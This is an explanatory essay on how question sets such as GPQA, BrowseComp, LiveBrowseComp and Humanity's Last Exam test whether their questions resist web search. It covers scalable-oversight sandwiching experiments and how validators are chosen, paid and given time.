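# Testing whether questions resist web search: non-expert validators, time limits and AI tools

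## What "Google-proof" means and why oversight research needs it

A question counts as "Google-proof" when people trained in its field can answer it but capable people from outside the field fail to do so within a fixed time, even with a web browser. The term is part of the name of GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of multiple-choice science questions that David Rein and seven colleagues published in 2023. AI developers mostly use GPQA to test language models, but Rein and his colleagues also intended it for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

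### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. A 2016 definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) attributes to Amodei and colleagues, concerns making the best use of limited human oversight. More staff can relieve a shortage of attention, but they help little if none of them understands the answer being checked. Google-proof questions pose this difficulty of understanding.

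Oversight methods include debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than either of them, and critique, in which a model points out flaws in an answer so that a person can assess it. Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. These experiments are awkward to set up because the researcher has to know the right answer to score a method, while the supervisor must not know it.

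Sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, meets this requirement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces the idea back to work by Irving and Askell in 2019. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then work with the model until they believe they are getting reliable results. They may not get help from experts or use anything experts have already written. Afterwards, experts judge how well the non-experts did. If the result is poor, the researchers change the method and repeat the cycle.

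Bowman and colleagues illustrate the design with medical advice. People with no clinical training would try to get consistently sound advice from a language model without consulting clinicians or the medical literature, and clinicians would then judge the results. The researchers hope to find methods that work on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to judge the work of a system that outperforms every expert.

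Experts are expensive, so Bowman and colleagues suggest using questions that already have an answer key and letting the key stand in for the experts. The key cannot serve as a check if experts cannot settle the answers, and a good score with the model's help does not show that non-experts supervised it if they could have reached the answers alone. In the first trial of the design, the researchers dropped two of their ten participants for doing too well unaided. One had answered 84% of a set of exam questions correctly, against 57% for the others.

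Sandwiching can also use tasks other than exam questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who wants a piece of software but cannot fully specify it, and experts judge how closely the resulting requirements document matches the user's intent. This is closer to real work, but it needs expert judgment each time, whereas an answer key can be reused.

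### Why the test includes the web

The unaided participants in the 2022 trial could not search the web. For a second task, the researchers gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The design needs participants to be at a disadvantage, but in both tasks the rules created that disadvantage. A supervisor at work can search the web and can usually take more time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) warn in *FindTheFlaws* that success on tasks made difficult by limited information or search restrictions may not carry over to more complex settings.

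If the answers in an experiment were a short search away, participants with a model would beat participants without one, but the difference would only show that the model saves people a search. It would not show whether they can catch a knowledgeable model in a mistake, because in practice they would look the answer up.

Web access and the ban on expert-written material apply at different stages, so they don't conflict, even though the web is full of such material. Validators have web access while researchers are selecting questions. A validator, a person who attempts a question without seeing the answer, searches freely, and the researchers discard questions that validators solve. The ban applies later, when a researcher uses the remaining questions in an oversight experiment. The researcher can then enforce the ban more easily, or relax it, because browsing has already proved of little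 use.

Non-experts can still do much worse than experts after searching the web, even though so much expert knowledge is online. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) gave 5,000 US adults a short description of a health problem and asked for the three most likely diagnoses, first from memory and then after searching the web however they liked. The share who named the right condition rose from 49.8% to 54.0%, after an average of 12 minutes of searching. A group of 21 primary care physicians reached 95.7% without the web. Most lay respondents (85%) kept their original diagnosis, and about one in three of those who changed it went from a right answer to a wrong one.

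These cases would make a poor Google-proof set, since half the respondents knew the answer before they searched. The respondents were also survey panelists who received standard pay and decided for themselves when to stop. People with more time and a reason to persist might have closed more of the gap. Even so, the two groups were still about 40 percentage points apart after the search, on plain descriptions of fewer than 50 words.

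### GPQA's figures

GPQA included only questions that showed a gap between expert and non-expert accuracy. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that it has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four answer choices, and that people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled non-experts, who had advanced training in another field, answered 34% correctly, despite spending more than 30 minutes per question on average with unrestricted web access. Random guessing would yield 25%.

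The non-experts' score of 34% suggests that, even with web search, they knew the answer to only about one question in eight. This estimate assumes that a person knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among four choices on the rest, which gives an expected score of *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 34% then corresponds to *k* = 12%, and a score of 65% to about 53%. The estimate is rough because real people also rule out choices they recognise as wrong.

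The experts' score is lower than one might expect from a reference group, but it rises to 74% after discounting the questions on which the experts later recognised their own mistakes. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key. Recchia and colleagues had new specialists review 198 of the questions and set seven aside because the specialists disagreed with the question's author.

Those 198 questions form GPQA Diamond, a stricter selection on which most model developers now report scores. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* shows the 65% and 34% figures beside Diamond, but they are for the full set. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page in a UK government collection of model tests, lists expert accuracy on Diamond as 69.7%.

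The GPQA paper says that the dataset's difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) disputes this claim, reporting a 77.7% correlation between a group of chat models' GPQA scores and a measure of their general ability. It argues that GPQA measures capability, and that a company could present a higher score as progress on safety when it has merely trained a better model. This is right about the scores of models working alone, but a sandwiching experiment uses the questions to compare people with and without a model's help, and the correlation does not apply to that comparison.

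Progress in AI is the larger difficulty, because sandwiching requires a model that performs worse than the experts. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA as clearly saturated, and Artificial Analysis lists a score of 96.3% on Diamond for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Researchers can still use these questions to sandwich older or smaller models, but no longer the best ones.

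### Four reasons a search fails

The 34% does not reveal why the searches failed. There are at least four possible reasons, and they matter differently for oversight.

**The answer is not online.** Experienced cheesemakers might learn from practice how long to wait before cutting a curd that squeaks on the knife but tears at the edge, and they might all agree on the answer, even though nobody has written it down.

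**The answer is online but hard to locate.** For example, the number of passengers a small island ferry carried in 1974 might be in a scanned annual report that the harbour authority posted under a file number and whose text no search engine has indexed. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean test for web-browsing models, consists of questions built to be hard to answer by direct search but easy to verify once someone has the answer. The obstacle can be trivial. *FineVerify* (2026) describes an OECD web page that shows figures for 2022 until the visitor selects 2023 with an on-page control. The page's address stays the same, so a program that reads static pages reports that the evidence is missing, even though a person could find it in seconds.

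**The searcher must derive the answer.** Suppose a question asks how many seconds a day a pendulum clock loses on top of a 3,000-metre mountain if it keeps perfect time at sea level. Even if no web page mentions this clock, someone who knows how gravity weakens with height, and how a pendulum's swing depends on gravity, can work out that the answer is about 40. The sample GPQA question that Inspect Evals prints is of this type. It describes two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds and asks for an energy difference large enough to tell them apart. A state that lasts a time τ has an energy uncertainty of about ħ/τ, where ħ is roughly 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. The uncertainties are about 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 7 × 10⁻⁸ electronvolts, and only one of the four choices, 10⁻⁴, is larger than both. A non-expert can easily find the formula online but has trouble knowing that the question calls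 for it.

**The searcher cannot recognise the answer.** Suppose a searcher has to name the species of a white mushroom that smells of flour. They find pages on an edible species and a poisonous one, and both seem to fit. The pages differ in a word about how the gills meet the stem, but the searcher overlooks it.

Experiments on news show that searching the web can worsen people's judgment. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that encouraging people to search made them more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, by 5.7 percentage points in the first of five experiments. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly judged an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed theirs to "false". The effect was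 concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality sources, so a shortage of good pages explains part of it. Chemistry exam questions, though, attract far less deliberate falsehood than popular news stories.

Questions whose answers are merely hard to locate are the least useful for oversight research. Once the model supplies the ferry figure with a link to the scan, the supervisor can check it in a minute. When the answer is a derivation, or a choice between two plausible mushrooms, the supervisor still has trouble checking it, and oversight researchers want to study that situation. Recchia and colleagues prepared such material from GPQA Diamond. They asked specialists to revise wrong solutions so that a non-expert would believe them even with a calculator and time to check formulas online. These instructions don't establish how many non-experts the solutions would deceive.

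A search can also fail because the question is flawed. *SearchArt* (2026), which describes a method for generating search tasks, points out that an unsolved question may be ambiguous, lack supporting evidence, have several defensible answers or conflict with its own answer key. The test therefore requires experts to succeed as well as non-experts to fail.

### Search resistance as a relation

A question is search-resistant if someone without the relevant expertise cannot find or work out the answer with specified tools in a specified time. This depends on the question, the person, the tools, the time allowed and the date of the attempt.

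Who does the searching matters because search skill depends partly on expertise. *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior* (White, Dumais and Teevan, 2009) studied logs of searches in medicine, finance, law and computer science and found that specialists search differently from people with little knowledge of the field. Earlier research had found that specialists also succeed more often. A chemist from a neighbouring speciality may be able to answer a question that a historian can't. Time also matters. The participants with five minutes for a long story answered about half the questions correctly on their own, compared with nearly 94% in published results for people with no time limit.

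The date matters because the web and the tools for searching it change. Once someone posts the cheesemaker's rule online, people can find it by searching. When Recchia and colleagues selected a set of medical questions, they reported that the answers did not appear on the first page of Google results as of May 2024. This check was much weaker than having a validator search for half an hour, because nobody tried a second query or followed a link, but readers can tell exactly what it covered.

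Questions are commonly called "Google-proof" when people struggle to answer them using ordinary web search. For GPQA, the full claim would specify skilled non-experts, unrestricted web access, an average of just over half an hour per question, and the year 2023. The 34% accuracy was measured under those conditions, so it doesn't estimate how well a physicist would do on the physics questions, or how well the same validators would do with a chat model.

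## How four datasets tested or asserted search resistance

GPQA, BrowseComp, LiveBrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam are question sets for testing AI systems, and their creators all describe the questions as hard to answer with a web search. For the first three, people who did not know the answers tried to find them. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers instead told contributors to write questions that a search would not answer, and then checked that language models got them wrong.

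### GPQA: experts and non-experts on the same questions

Specialists wrote the questions for Rein and his colleagues. Another specialist in the field tried each question, the writer revised it, and one more specialist tried the revised version. Three skilled non-experts then tried to answer it, using the web but not language models.

These attempts determined which questions went into GPQA Diamond, the stricter selection. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that a question qualified if both experts answered it correctly and most of the non-experts answered it incorrectly. With three non-experts, a question could qualify even if one of them answered correctly. This is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, because a validator may guess right.

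Requiring experts to answer correctly screens out flawed questions, but selecting questions by their results also exaggerates the gap between experts and non-experts. Some questions enter Diamond partly because an expert guessed well or a non-expert guessed badly, and that luck won't carry over to a new group. Inspect Evals lists expert accuracy on Diamond as 69.7%, which is low for questions that two experts had already answered correctly. The figure presumably comes from other experts who took the questions later. New non-experts would probably do a little better than the original ones, because the questions weren't selected using their answers.

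Six years earlier, Dhingra, Mazaitis and Cohen (2017) made a similar comparison in *QUASAR* and found almost no gap between the two groups. They built one set of questions about software and another of general trivia. The software questions were definitions with a term missing. One describes JavaScript as a language for server-side scripting and something else, and the missing term is "client-side". For each set, they recruited one expert, who worked closed-book (without outside resources), and between one and three non-experts, who could use a search engine.

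On the software questions, the experienced programmer scored 46.8% and the non-experts 50.0%. On the trivia questions, the enthusiast matched the answer key exactly 54.7% of the time and the non-experts 51.5%. On a more lenient score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, they were nearly equal at 60.4 and 60.6.

Each set had only one expert, so differences this small mean little. The non-experts' search was also easier than it would have been on the open web, because their search engine covered only a fixed collection of short passages that the researchers had gathered for these questions. Even so, people without programming experience did as well on the specialised software questions, once they could search, as an experienced programmer who missed more than half of them. A technical subject does not make a question search-resistant, so questions on technical subjects also need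 to be tested.

### BrowseComp: working backwards from a fact

BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, tests whether AI systems can find obscure information on the web. Its 1,266 questions have short answers, and most of the difficulty is in finding them.

Wei and his colleagues had each writer start from a known fact and add constraints until the question pointed to that fact without naming it. The writer then checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that current models could not find it. The question also had to be hard enough that another person could not answer it within 10 minutes. If that person did, the writer revised the question.

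One BrowseComp question asks for the name of a learning institution and gives clues such as a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. Many institutions fit each clue, so searching for any single clue returns too many candidates. Someone who has the name can check it against the clues fairly quickly.

Combining several weak clues can make a question hard to search, but it can also leave more than one correct answer. Suppose there are 20,000 colleges and each clue fits one in twenty of them. A searcher who starts from one clue has 1,000 colleges to check. Four unrelated clues together would rule out nearly all of them, but there would still be about a 12% chance that some other college fits all four. The writer knows that the intended answer fits the clues but not that it is the only one that does, so a person marked wrong may have found a different correct answer.

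The writer's own searches are a weak test. Five simple searches can rule out a question whose answer appears when the question is typed in, but a determined searcher would look up the clues separately and combine the results. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese counterpart, requires nine searches, with writers trying three keyword combinations on each of Baidu, Bing and Google. These writers still know the answer, though, and are only checking whether it turns up.

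The attempt by another person is better evidence, because that person has to work out what to search for. But it is only one person searching for 10 minutes, and someone unfamiliar with the topic might spend most of that time learning what the clues refer to. A person who solves a question also knows its answer and cannot test the revised version, so that version has not passed this test unless someone else tries it.

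### LiveBrowseComp: three people and 30 minutes

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a set of 335 questions in the style of BrowseComp, with more human checking. Each question depends on something that became public in the 90 days before the set was built, so that AI systems could not answer it from memory.

The process begins with a recent event from one of six public databases, which cover news, films and television, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. The researchers looked for events that had attracted little attention. They reduced about 459,000 news articles to roughly 1,000, and favoured films with few viewer ratings and no box-office revenue. They also left out facts that might still change, such as a film's total earnings while it is in cinemas.

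A writer then researches the event and turns it into a question. The question must take several steps and more than one source to answer, and it must have a single short answer that reliable pages confirm. The answer must not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question's text or a trivial rewording of it. The writer records every page visited and sets out the chain of evidence from the question to the answer.

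One example in the paper starts from an eight-minute film, *Where do I go from Here?*, released in Britain in March 2026. The question asks for the title but leaves out the names of everyone involved. It describes one production company as named after a 1970s financial planning method in which every budget starts from zero, and the other as having a five-letter name. It adds that the film is about diaspora and the search for home, and that one artist directed it and played the lead.

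Pasting this question into a search engine is unlikely to help. A better approach is to work out that the method is zero-based budgeting, look for a production company with a similar name, and go through its films. None of these steps requires specialist training, but the searcher has to think of them and may follow several wrong leads first. The rule about three pages of results does not cover this kind of search, so it is little help in estimating how long a patient person would take to find the answer.

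A separate team then checks each question in three ways.

The first check is for correctness and uniqueness. Verifiers visit the pages in the writer's chain of evidence and confirm that the answer satisfies every clue. The researchers also run four language models with search tools eight times each to find other possible answers, producing up to 32 candidates per question. The verifiers check these against the clues and remove the question if another answer fits. This addresses the weakness of working backwards from a fact, but it can only catch alternatives that a model suggests. A question stays in even if the models find the intended answer, so this step does not select for questions that defeat AI.

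The second check is for difficulty. Three annotators who had no part in writing the question or checking its evidence try to solve it using only web search. They record the pages they visit and the time they spend. If any of them solves it within 30 minutes, the researchers exclude the question.

The third check tests whether the question depends on new information. Verifiers search for an older page that could replace each recent page in the chain of evidence. If they can replace all the recent pages, the researchers discard the question.

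Three people carry out each check independently, and a fourth compares their forms and settles any disagreement. In the paper's example, two verifiers accept the evidence and the third reports that a page no longer loads. The fourth person tries the page again, looks for another source if it still doesn't load, and makes the final decision. The difficulty check leaves less to settle, because a single success excludes a question. The fourth person can still confirm that the reported solution was correct and came within the time limit.

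This is a much more demanding test than BrowseComp's single 10-minute attempt. The annotators all had at least an undergraduate degree and had practised on BrowseComp questions, so they knew what kind of search to expect. However, the published rule requires only that the question not be solved within 30 minutes, and sets no minimum effort. An attempt counts as "not solved within 30 minutes" whether the annotator gives up after 10 minutes or searches for the full half hour. The recorded times would show the difference, but they don't affect whether the question is kept.

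The researchers also gave questions from both sets to another group of annotators, who again had only web search but had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. This group solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. People with similar skills and more time could therefore solve nearly a third of the questions that had gone unsolved in three attempts of up to half an hour.

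The two figures are surprisingly close, since LiveBrowseComp had the stricter test. One explanation is that its question writers had trained on BrowseComp and were aiming for the same difficulty, so how they wrote the questions mattered more than the filter that followed. The result also means that the 30-minute rule should not be read as a measure of difficulty. It removes the easiest questions, and the rest range from those that need another half hour to those most people would never solve.

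### Humanity's Last Exam: a rule for writers and a filter for models

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects, including mathematics, law and classical ballet. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to it. Questions must be "precise, unambiguous, solvable, and non-searchable". Writers are expected to make their questions non-searchable, but the procedure does much less to check this than to check whether models fail.

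A contributor submits a question with its answer and an explanation, and language models then attempt the question. Questions with images go to four models and text-only questions to six, including GPT-4o and o1, which were among the best available in late 2024. A question that asks for an exact answer advances only if every model gets it wrong. A multiple-choice question can advance if one model gets it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to defeat the models, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

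The reviewers have a graduate degree in a relevant field. They are instructed to give a score of zero to any question that is searchable on the web, but the estimated time for a review is three to five minutes. In that time, they also have to consider the question's difficulty, clarity and formatting, and the contributor's explanation. They do not have to verify the answer if this would take more than five minutes.

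A second round of review picks the best questions. Its instructions define "found online" as found with a simple search, and they allow questions whose answers appear in a research paper, journal or book. One published question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. If an anatomy paper gives the number, the question still meets the rule, even though a non-expert might find the paper and copy the answer.

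These reviewers have training in the subject, see the answer, and are not asked to find it independently, so they are not validators in the sense used for the other datasets. The published procedure has no step in which a non-expert tries to answer a question within a time limit. The three to five minutes is for reading and scoring a submission, so it is not comparable to BrowseComp's 10 minutes or LiveBrowseComp's 30.

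Failure by models is a poor substitute for this missing step. The models had no search tools, so a question about a village custom could defeat all of them even if the answer was easy to find on the village's website. The filter can also remove questions that do resist search. For example, it would drop a chemistry problem that no historian could solve with a browser if one of the models could solve it.

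*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the contributors published in *Nature*, describes how the organisers looked for searchable questions after releasing the set. They ran models with and without search, and marked a question as potentially searchable if a model answered it correctly only with search. People then examined the marked questions and removed those that were easy to find.

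This is the closest Humanity's Last Exam comes to testing search resistance, and it probably caught the most obvious cases. But people examined only the questions a model had already solved by searching, and the search models, GPT-4o search and Perplexity Sonar, were early products of their kind. Programs also miss some pages that people can use easily, such as the OECD page with its on-page control. Leading models scored about the same before and after the removals, which suggests that the removed questions had little effect on scores, but we cannot infer from this how many of the remaining answers a person could find.

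The organisers also checked whether experts agree with the answer key. From two audit rounds of 200 sampled questions each, they estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. The figure was about 18% for questions in biology, chemistry and health, and rose to 25% if one expert's objection was enough to count. A question qualified for GPQA Diamond only if two experts answered it correctly. For Humanity's Last Exam, the evidence that experts can reach the answers comes from samples, and an expert who disagrees with the answer key may be right.

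### The procedures compared

The table shows who had to fail a question, and under what conditions, for it to stay in each dataset. The GPQA row covers the Diamond subset.

| Dataset | Validators | Number per question | Time | Tools | Failure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Skilled non-experts | Three | More than 30 minutes on average across GPQA | Web, but no language models | Keep if most non-experts are wrong and both experts are right |
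| BrowseComp | Another person | One | 10 minutes | Web | Revise if the person finds the answer in time |
| LiveBrowseComp | Trained annotators with at least an undergraduate degree | Three | 30 minutes | Web search only | Exclude if any annotator solves it in time |
| Humanity's Last Exam | None (language models instead) | Four or six models | No human time limit | No search tools | Keep if all models are wrong, or all but one on multiple-choice questions |

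The same question can pass under one of these rules and fail under another. Suppose three people try a question, and one finds the answer after 20 minutes while the other two never do. The question would pass under BrowseComp's rule, whichever of the three had tried it, because nobody found the answer within 10 minutes. It would fail under LiveBrowseComp's rule because one person succeeded. It could still enter GPQA Diamond if both experts were right, since two of the three non-experts were wrong. For Humanity's Last Exam, the outcome would depend on the models and the reviewers, not on these three people's attempts.

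Answer format explains part of this difference. A LiveBrowseComp annotator who names the right eight-minute film has almost certainly found it, so it makes sense to act on a single success, whereas a GPQA validator who picks the right option may have guessed. GPQA's more lenient rule therefore doesn't mean that its answers are easier to find.

The validators' backgrounds also affect what their failure means. GPQA's non-experts were skilled scientists who could probably read a technical paper even if they did not fully understand it, so their failure suggests that general academic skill is not enough. LiveBrowseComp's annotators were practised searchers, so their failure suggests that the information is hard to find. If the two groups exchanged questions, the annotators would probably find GPQA at least as hard as the scientists did, but the scientists might be no better than the annotators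 at finding an obscure film.

### Three claims under one label

People use "Google-proof" and similar phrases for all of these sets, but the procedures support three different claims.

The weakest claim is that nobody will find the answer quickly. Phan and colleagues write that their questions "cannot be quickly answered via internet retrieval". BrowseComp's procedure supports a more definite version, because it has a person try to find the answer within 10 minutes. Neither procedure gives much reason to think that a question would remain unanswered after an afternoon's work, and people who spent at least two hours on BrowseComp questions solved three in ten.

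LiveBrowseComp supports the claim that practised searchers do not find the answer in 30 minutes. This is more informative, but it is still a claim about how hard the answer is to find. Anyone given the chain of evidence, which consists of public web pages, can follow it without special training. The researchers did not compare experts with non-experts, and for most of the questions it is hard to say who an expert would be. Someone who follows independent film might have an advantage on one question but not on the next, which could be about a flaw in an email program.

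GPQA's results from experts and non-experts together support the claim that people need expertise to answer its questions, at least within about half an hour and without AI. Quasar shows why testing non-experts matters. Its software questions seemed to require expertise until non-experts with a search engine matched the expert.

The third claim is the important one for oversight research. A supervisor can quickly check a film's title against the pages a model cites, but may still not know whether the physics in a GPQA answer is right after opening every cited page.

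Later descriptions often lose these distinctions. Inspect Evals introduces GPQA as a test of scientific understanding "beyond basic internet searches", although its validators' results support a much stronger claim. In *BEARCUBS*, Song, Thai and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea for questions that most people can answer. They cite GPQA when they explain that they asked for questions "adversarial to Google Search", and their 111 questions include tasks such as watching a video or exploring a virtual tour. The answers did not appear directly in Google's results, but people using a browser answered 84.7% of the questions correctly and took less than five minutes on average. These people had not seen the questions before and could give up after 15 minutes.

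## Choosing the validators, their pay and their time

A validator's failure to answer a question means little if the person could not have understood the answer, did not really try, or was a few minutes away from finding it. Researchers can guard against these problems in how they recruit validators, how they pay them and how long they let them search.

### What each kind of validator's failure shows

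When skilled non-experts fail, it is probably because they lack knowledge specific to the field. GPQA's non-experts were doctoral candidates in other subjects who had an incentive to succeed, according to the independent commentary *gpqa is not a reasoning benchmark*.

This inference only works if the validator is an outsider, and fields overlap. A physical chemist, for example, knows a good deal of quantum mechanics. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected questions from specialists in 32 fields for *EXPERTQA*, and counted people as experts if they had formal education in the field and at least three years of work experience in it. These criteria are sensible for choosing experts, but failing to meet them doesn't make someone a non-expert. A student two years into a virology doctorate might not qualify, but she isn't an outsider to the field. Leaving such people out of both groups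 is safer.

When a trained search annotator fails to answer a question, the information is probably hard to find. In *K-BrowseComp*, four native Korean speakers attempted 60 of the questions. They solved only one of the 30 written by people and eight of the 30 written by an AI agent, and unfamiliarity with the language cannot explain their failures. But if the same annotators failed on a physics derivation, we would learn little, because they may never have studied the physics.

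A novice's failure is the hardest to interpret. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology questions to ten people whose backgrounds included English, film, communications and psychology. One participant with only web access wrote that the available resources were "far too complex for me to understand". A biologist from a neighbouring speciality might have found the same answer in ten minutes. Novices are suitable for testing what an untrained member of the public could do, as in this study, but less so for oversight research, where the supervisor will usually have some relevant training.

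If a novice with a film degree finds the answer to a biology question, however, the question does not require a biologist. A skilled non-expert's success is less informative, because they may have drawn on scientific training that most people lack. Researchers can therefore save money by giving questions to the cheapest validators first and reserving the skilled non-experts for the questions that remain.

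### Why failure is a poor thing to pay for

A validator can fail a question without trying, and some pay schemes reward this. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of 97 papers on how people make decisions with AI, quotes one study that paid $17 for a task because it had taken about an hour in trials. With that payment, a validator who gave up after ten minutes would earn $102 an hour. Hourly pay removes the reward for leaving early, but a validator who has stopped thinking still earns as much as one who is searching hard.

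Validators who make little effort make the questions look harder than they are. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, similarly warns that if researchers do too little to bring out people's best performance, the human score may be artificially low and the model may look more dangerous than it is.

The writer's incentives can be worse. If researchers pay the writer a bonus whenever validators get a question wrong, the easiest way to earn it is to write a confusing question. Suppose a writer asks when a bridge opened but doesn't say whether to trains or to cars. Three validators might find the right page and all give the wrong year. The writer would earn the bonus, even though the errors came from the wording and don't show that the question resists web search.

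*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a set of questions about long articles and stories. For each question, five validators had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer, while others read the whole text with no time limit. The question's writer earned a bonus only if most of the hurried readers were wrong and the unhurried readers were right. Confusing wording would tend to mislead both groups, so it was unlikely to earn the bonus. The unhurried readers also judged whether each question was answerable and unambiguous. The researchers dropped any question that a majority of these readers rejected or on which no answer won a majority, which left 6,737 of the 7,620 questions.

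Selecting questions that people get wrong tends to select flawed ones too, and a second group of readers reduces this effect without removing it. Individual readers judged the hard questions answerable and unambiguous 92.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the easy ones. When new readers answered a sample without a time limit, their majority answer was right on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones. Some of the hard questions are presumably difficult even for a careful reader, without being flawed.

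For a Google-proof set, experts can replace the unhurried readers, so a writer should earn the bonus only if experts answer correctly and non-experts don't. Questions about obscure facts may have no natural experts, which makes this harder to arrange. Someone can check the answer against the evidence, but they may not notice that a clue is vague because they already have the answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, used AI agents to write 800 questions about recent events, and had the agents make dates and descriptions vaguer so that the questions would be harder. When people checked 400 of the questions with the evidence in front of them, 87.8% passed every check. The rest had some fault, and a validator might search for a long time without realizing that the question was faulty.

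### Making an honest attempt worthwhile

The most direct remedy is to pay validators for correct answers. Pang and colleagues paid their hurried readers $2.25 for ten questions, plus 20 cents for each correct answer. The average bonus was $1.03, or about five correct answers. Guessing among the four choices would have earned 50 cents on average, so trying earned readers only about 53 cents more for 11 or 12 minutes of work. That is a fairly weak incentive, and a bonus for a two-hour search would need to be much larger.

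Evidence from a related setting suggests that bonuses help modestly. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of how people answer questions with the help of chat models, compared pilots with and without incentives. Average accuracy was higher with incentives in 19 of 27 comparisons, and the paper describes the improvement as "a little". Participants answered maths questions in one sitting. Persistence probably matters more in a long search, so incentives might too, but the experiment did not test this.

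Paying for correct answers also gives validators a reason to cheat, for example by using a chat model when the rules forbid it. The ChatBench researchers warned participants that using outside tools could affect their pay, and checked whether accuracy had risen implausibly in the pilot with incentives. In Zhang and colleagues' study, most of the people who did the written tasks were staff on an hourly wage with no performance bonus, so they had little reason to cheat or to keep going when a question was difficult. Researchers who want determined validators have to offer a reward and check for cheating.

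Attention checks are of limited use because they can identify a person who is clicking at random, but not one who reads the question carefully, runs two searches and gives up. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a study that recruited experienced fact-checkers with good approval ratings and mixed simple factual questions and instructions into the work as checks. Only four of the 424 participants failed them.

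Pang and colleagues used a better check. One question in ten was a "catch" question that they wrote themselves to confirm that readers were making a real effort to find answers in the text. A search test could do the same with questions that take 10 or 15 minutes of competent searching to answer. A validator who misses most of those is either not trying or not able to search, and their failures on the other questions should not count.

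*LiveBrowseComp* tests prospective annotators' ability before they begin work. Each attempts ten BrowseComp questions using only web search and must solve at least two. They must spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, so someone who solves exactly two will have spent at least 16 hours on the other eight.

Requiring two correct answers out of ten is reasonable for questions this hard. An annotator with a 30% chance of solving each question would pass about 85% of the time, while one with a 10% chance would pass about 26% of the time. The screening therefore removes most poor searchers, but some can still pass.

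The annotators and verifiers earned about $9.60 an hour through an annotation company. At that rate, three half-hour attempts cost up to $14.40 per question in wages, while three two-hour attempts would cost $57.60. The difference helps explain why researchers screen their annotators with a two-hour rule and then test the questions with a 30-minute one.

A minimum time works best with hourly pay, because validators are then paid for the extra time. With a fixed fee per question, the minimum lowers their hourly earnings, which they may resent. Malaviya and colleagues paid $15 an hour and added a bonus when the work took longer than expected, which also avoids penalising thorough work.

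However, a minimum time before giving up doesn't apply to validators who confidently submit a wrong answer, as happened in seven of the 60 attempts in K-BrowseComp's trial. The researcher could tell them that the answer is wrong and let them continue, but on a multiple-choice question that would rule out one of the options.

A record of the pages each person visited, such as LiveBrowseComp's annotators keep, makes these failures easier to interpret. A long list of relevant pages suggests a real attempt, while two queries followed by a 25-minute gap do not. The record can also show that a validator opened the page with the answer and moved on. For oversight research, it matters that this person located the answer but had trouble recognising it. Software that records the browsing would be more reliable than a record kept by hand, since people can invent or forget entries.

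### Minimum and maximum times

Papers use "two hours" to mean either the minimum time before a validator may give up or the maximum time allowed. A minimum prevents early quitting, whereas a maximum lets validators leave after five minutes and cuts off anyone still working at the deadline, even if they are about to succeed. A careful test might use both, for example requiring at least 45 minutes and allowing up to two hours.

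The table compares time rules from five projects. The projects used different questions and different people, so their results do not show how much each extra hour helps.

| Time | Project | What the rule means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | BrowseComp | Maximum for one person | The writer revises the question if that person solves it |
| 30 minutes | *LiveBrowseComp*, selecting questions | Maximum for each of three people | One success excludes the question |
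| 30 minutes | *K-BrowseComp* | Maximum for one person | 15% solved |
| 90 minutes | Zhang and colleagues, four of eight question sets | Maximum, but people could stop when they made no progress | Scores with only the web changed little over time |
| Two hours | Wang and colleagues | Maximum for one person | 22% solved |
| Two hours | *LiveBrowseComp*, comparing two datasets | Minimum before giving up | 30% of BrowseComp and 31% of LiveBrowseComp questions solved |

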